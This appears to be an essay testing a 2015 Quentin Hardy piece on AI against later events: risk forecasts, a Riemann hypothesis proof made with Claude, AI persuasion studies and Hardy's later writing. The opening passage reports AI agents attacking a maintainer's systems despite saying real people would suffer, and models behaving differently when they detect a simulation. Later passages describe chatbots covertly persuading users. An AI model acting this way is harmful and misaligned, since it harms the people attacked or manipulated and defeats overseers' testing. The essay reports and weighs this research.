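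Six of the seven models, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would suffer. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three models. A model may also act differently because it detects that it is in a simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it detected this too often.

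Neither investigation had to determine whether the systems were conscious, a question experts are far from settling. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues reported a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. The median estimates were a 1 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience existed by 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

Hardy's argument has a problem whether or not the agents of July 2026 had an inner life. If they had none, then software can attack people's computers without one. If they did have one, engineers produced it without first learning how to program boredom and mortality, so the difficulty Hardy relied on did not protect us.

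### How much harm so far?

Breaking into a website is a long way from killing mankind, and the record supports Hardy on this point. In the nearly twelve years since his essay, AI has caused no catastrophe of the kind people feared.

METR also judged the immediate danger to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely, as of July 2026, to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. Their review was light and relied entirely on the company's own report. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew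 on much fuller access to internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Hardy judged the danger low because machines had no inner life, a reason that would hold until someone learned how to program a self. METR's reviewers also judged it low, but because the machines weren't capable enough, and AI companies are spending enormous sums to make them more capable. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one.

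The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI is safe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet Hardy rightly lists nuclear war as a serious threat. He can't consistently do that and also take reassurance from the lack of an AI catastrophe.

### Enlightenment without a companion

Hardy was just as doubtful about the kindly machine, which would "illuminate us as never before". On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their field. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

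Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million, the formula gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. Roughly, they grow hardly faster than the square root of the number.

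According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis.

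Hardy's dismissal of Deep Blue would not apply to this result, which answered a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. As with the attacks, we can explain what Claude contributed without supposing that it was fond of mathematicians or longed for stimulation.

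It is less clear whether the proof illuminates anything. It is about 17 million lines of code. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have an explanation they can follow. Hardy's optimists hoped for a companion that would enlighten them, and one that could only confirm the answer would disappoint them. But the problem is how the proof is explained, and it's hard to see how giving Claude a fear of death would fix that.

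The optimists also hoped for comfort. Many people do now turn to AI for companionship, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

### Plague, war and machines

Hardy ranked malevolent AI last among the dangers we face for decades to come, and events can test this ranking more directly than anything else in the essay. Covid-19 spread around the world five years after the essay and killed millions. Scientists still dispute whether the virus reached people from animals or a laboratory, but Hardy was right to put plague on the list.

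Forecasters still take his older dangers seriously. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated a 23 per cent chance that war would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten, and a 22 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would.

For a direct comparison with AI, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022. It gathered 169 people, according to Longterm Wiki: some were experts in particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers:

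| Cause and who was asked | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Pandemics, superforecasters | – | – | 1.8% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war fit Hardy's ranking well, especially up to 2050, which is about as far ahead as "decades" usually means. For the period up to the end of the century, the superforecasters ranked AI slightly above pandemics. The AI experts were far more worried about AI, though some of them may have entered the field because they were already worried.

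The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that this time the answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 5 and 10 per cent.

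The experts also estimated the danger from all causes together. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 per cent of it to AI, so Hardy's ranking could still be right. With rapid progress, the share was about two-thirds, so AI would be a greater danger than plague, nuclear war and everything else combined. The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face attack and five months before the Riemann proof. The proof resembles the intellectual work in the rapid scenario, but that scenario also requires machines that match people at physical work.

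Some experts in the survey doubted that anyone could separate AI from the other dangers, and plague illustrates the difficulty. In a study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a large epidemic caused by people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. Hardy listed plague and malevolent AI as separate dangers, but by these estimates AI could make a plague five times as likely without any malice.

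His forecast covers the two decades from January 2015, so it can't fail outright before 2035. Even then, people will still be comparing chances, because most of the disasters on the list may not have happened.

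## Have computers changed people as Hardy said, and what has he written since?

Hardy's claims about people are easier to test than his ranking of dangers, because he thought the changes had already begun by 2015. He believed that computer translation had broken down the language barrier. That was an exaggeration then and is less of one now. Language models translate everyday text between widely written languages in seconds, but they learn from text, so they do worse in languages that people seldom write down. A fluent translation can also be wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the original language has no easy way to tell. A mistake hardly matters in a menu, but it does in a contract or a medical diagnosis. Translation also can't help people who share a language but are bitterly divided, as they often are.

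### Can computers control what people want?

Hardy warned of "tracking humans to better control their movements and desires." A chatbot can now argue with each person separately, and in 2026 two groups of researchers measured how much this influences people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare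 and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won comfortably:

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

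In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after about four and a half months.

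Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and spent several minutes on it. A company that wanted to steer its users secretly would have to do so while they were asking about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In the study, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

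The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary from person to person.) If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted about 1 per cent of the vote and the open conversation 21 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate is too small to distinguish from no effect.

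One reason is that people rarely gave the chatbot an opening. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because participants who had given the most openings in earlier chats went on to have more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as those who had given the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be a weak argument. People in the covert group also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

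Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be subtle, and they only gave it instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so covert persuasion would probably achieve even less on a subject like abortion. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Neither study fits Hardy's picture of control through tracking very well. AI was most persuasive when it argued openly, with many facts, to strangers. The covert chatbot had little effect, even though it had weeks of earlier conversations with its users and many had also given it a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. Hardy also worried about advertising and social media, which neither group tested, although Velez and colleagues note that earlier research found modest effects from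 political messages tailored to individuals. Changing someone's opinion about basic income is also very different from changing their desires. The studies show that AI can, for a while, change what people think about a policy or get them to give up a few pence, but not that anyone can use it to decide what other people want from life.

### Solitude and thinking for oneself

Hardy suspected that constant connection could "extinguish all ideas of solitude and selfhood." He meant connection to other people, but many people now also talk to AI. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93 per cent of all respondents had at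 least one strong friendship in person. The survey doesn't show whether AI friends make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to look for AI friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, could lead to both.

Loneliness is also different from the loss of solitude that Hardy feared. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening could have very little time alone with their thoughts and still be lonely.

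*We shall require a substantially new manner of thinking*, a post on the blog (Roughly) Daily, excerpts the novelist Robin Sloan, who suggests why solitude might matter. Sloan writes that a language model can only "think" by producing more text, while a person often goes quiet because the words for a new idea don't exist yet. "Human thinking often washes the dishes, then goes for a walk," Sloan writes. If Sloan is right, people who take every half-formed question to a chatbot may miss the stage when they would have had their own idea.

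Some evidence suggests that people think less hard when they use AI. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom (Roughly) Daily also excerpts, describes a survey in which Microsoft researchers asked 319 people who use AI at work detailed questions about roughly a thousand examples of tasks. People generally put less effort into critical thinking when AI helped them, and the drop was larger among those who trusted AI more. The survey relied on self-reports, and Hoel concedes that there isn't yet good evidence that AI causes a lasting decline.

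Less effort isn't always a loss, either. Hoel points out that weak chess players think about individual pieces, while strong ones think about patterns of pieces. He guesses that AI will similarly help skilled workers think about larger patterns, but become "a crutch" for others. Hardy, by contrast, wrote as though computers were changing everyone's mind in the same direction.

Hardy counted the coming of print among earlier changes in human consciousness, and people complained about print too. In a history of distraction that (Roughly) Daily excerpts, Joe Stadolnik quotes the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi, who blamed printing for sloppy reading. More than a thousand years earlier, Seneca had complained that having many books was a distraction. An old complaint can still be true, and print may well have changed how people read, as Hardy believed. But people kept a sense of self, which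 is some reason to doubt that chatbots will end it.

### In what sense is the A.I. us?

Hardy's line "We have met the A.I., and it is us" may be true in a sense he did not spell out, because language models learn from human writing, much as Andy Clark expected in 2015. That writing includes stories about AI, and researchers have since tested whether such stories affect how a model behaves.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that older versions of Anthropic's Claude behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well, and after training on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test that used fictional dilemmas. A model trained instead on cases like those in the test did better on that test but not on separate audits.

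This complicates Hardy's comparison with the maps. A mapmaker couldn't create a headless man by drawing one, but a story about an AI can become part of the training data for the next one. If stories about good machines improve a model, stories about murderous ones might make it worse, though the experiments don't establish this. The researchers deliberately chose the good stories and trained on them, whereas tales of killer robots are a small part of everything a model learns from. Still, Hardy treated the beasts only as reflections of the people who imagine them, but they may also influence what those people build.

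Hardy wrote that people were building the new intelligent beings "within themselves", which is a stronger claim than that the beings came from people. Learning from human writing doesn't make a model human, just as learning to speak from her parents doesn't make a child her parents. Hardy's claim also fits badly with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were separate systems acting on other people's computers.

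The coaching experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a more ordinary example. They gave 43 of the elite debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters learned to write somewhat longer messages with 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. Most of the AI's advantage came from writing faster than any human can, so the debaters could not absorb it through practice.

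A political campaign that wants this ability therefore has to use the machine and depend on whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In the covert experiment, voters used a chatbot as their own assistant while it followed the researchers' instructions to argue against them. The new intelligence is not really within ourselves if other people can give it orders so easily.

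Hardy also predicted that people would stop calling the new intelligence artificial once it became dominant. Everyday language is moving in that direction. Sloan complains that AI companies now advertise models with "thinking" modes and "reasoning" abilities, and fears that "thinking" may already have lost its older meaning. But the companies apply these words to their machines, while Hardy expected people to apply them to themselves.

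### Hardy after 2015

Hardy left journalism two years after the essay to join Google, which builds AI. According to the Times's announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, he would explain Google Cloud's business to customers, and his last day at the paper was 3 February 2017. Vivek (2017), in *New York Times technology editor quits to join Google*, quotes him as saying that "AI will remake the world on a scale of electricity".

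In the essay, Hardy compared AI to monsters and used it mostly as a name for what people feared in themselves. By 2017 he was comparing it to electricity and describing it as a powerful technology in its own right. He was about to join a company that sold AI, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. But the new comparison also suggests a danger that the essay left out. Electricity can kill people without any malice, and people fit fuses to protect themselves from it.

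By July 2024 Hardy had started a newsletter called Technohumanism, which the (Roughly) Daily blog post *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us* (2024) recommended as new. The blog describes a later piece in the newsletter, "Horseless Carriages, Digital Paint, AI", as a meditation on how new technologies shape language and thought, a subject Hardy had written about in his Times article on the word "phone".

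In "Ricky Jay's Thumb", which (Roughly) Daily excerpted in August 2025, Hardy recalls watching the magician Ricky Jay handle a deck of cards. While Jay talked to the audience, he ran his thumb along the deck and seemed to know where every card was. Hardy writes that years of practice had extended Jay's talent "beyond his body into the deck of cards." He compares Jay to other performers who merged with an instrument or an act, and says the goal of such dedication is "an escape into a new self."

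The idea that a person can join with an object and become someone new comes from the 2015 essay, but Hardy's attitude has changed. In 2015 he half welcomed and half dreaded the transformation, which was happening to everyone through devices that demanded very little of them. He is plainly in awe of Jay's transformation, which Jay had to work for. The 2015 essay ended by saying that people don't want to change too much, but Hardy now ends by saying that the will to transform is in everyone. The contrast between Jay and a phone user may explain both attitudes, though Hardy doesn't draw it himself. Jay became more skilled through enormous effort, while the workers in the Microsoft survey used a tool that let them put in less.

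Hardy returns to hybrids of man and animal in "Kale Salad with Ash", which is excerpted in a February 2026 post on (Roughly) Daily, *They are strange times, times of beginnings and endings*. Over lunch in San Francisco, he and the journalist Ashlee Vance discuss "biohackers", amateurs who experiment on living things and sometimes on themselves. Hardy imagines people taking a cruise into international waters to change their genes or blend two animals into a third, like the mad scientist in H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau*. The changes he traced to phones and search engines in 2015 could now involve people's bodies.

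He is also more careful about causes than he was in the essay. He says that in several industries he has seen prices fall, newcomers ignore the old rules, and large amounts of new data change how people understand the subject. Reading the first human genome cost $2.7 billion, he writes, and a home genetic engineering kit now costs $2,500. But he warns that cheap equipment doesn't guarantee breakthroughs. Biology is far more complex than electronics, and AI needs huge quantities of clean, standardised data, which someone experimenting in a converted apartment is unlikely to produce. In the 2015 essay he said, without elaborating, that there was little evidence for thinking machines, but here he explains what the optimists lack and why they need it.

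Towards the end of the lunch, Hardy asks whether people have ever before created a future in which they would live in ways "they couldn't even recognize". Vance suggests the age of explorers. Hardy replies that the Aztecs may at first have taken the Spaniards on their horses for a new hybrid of god and animal. He calls what followed "business as usual": the Spaniards got off their horses and started killing people, much as the Aztecs had been doing.

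Hardy tells the story to make the same point he made in 2015, that the strange beast turns out to be human. But if the Aztecs did mistake what they saw for a hybrid, they were still right to fear it.
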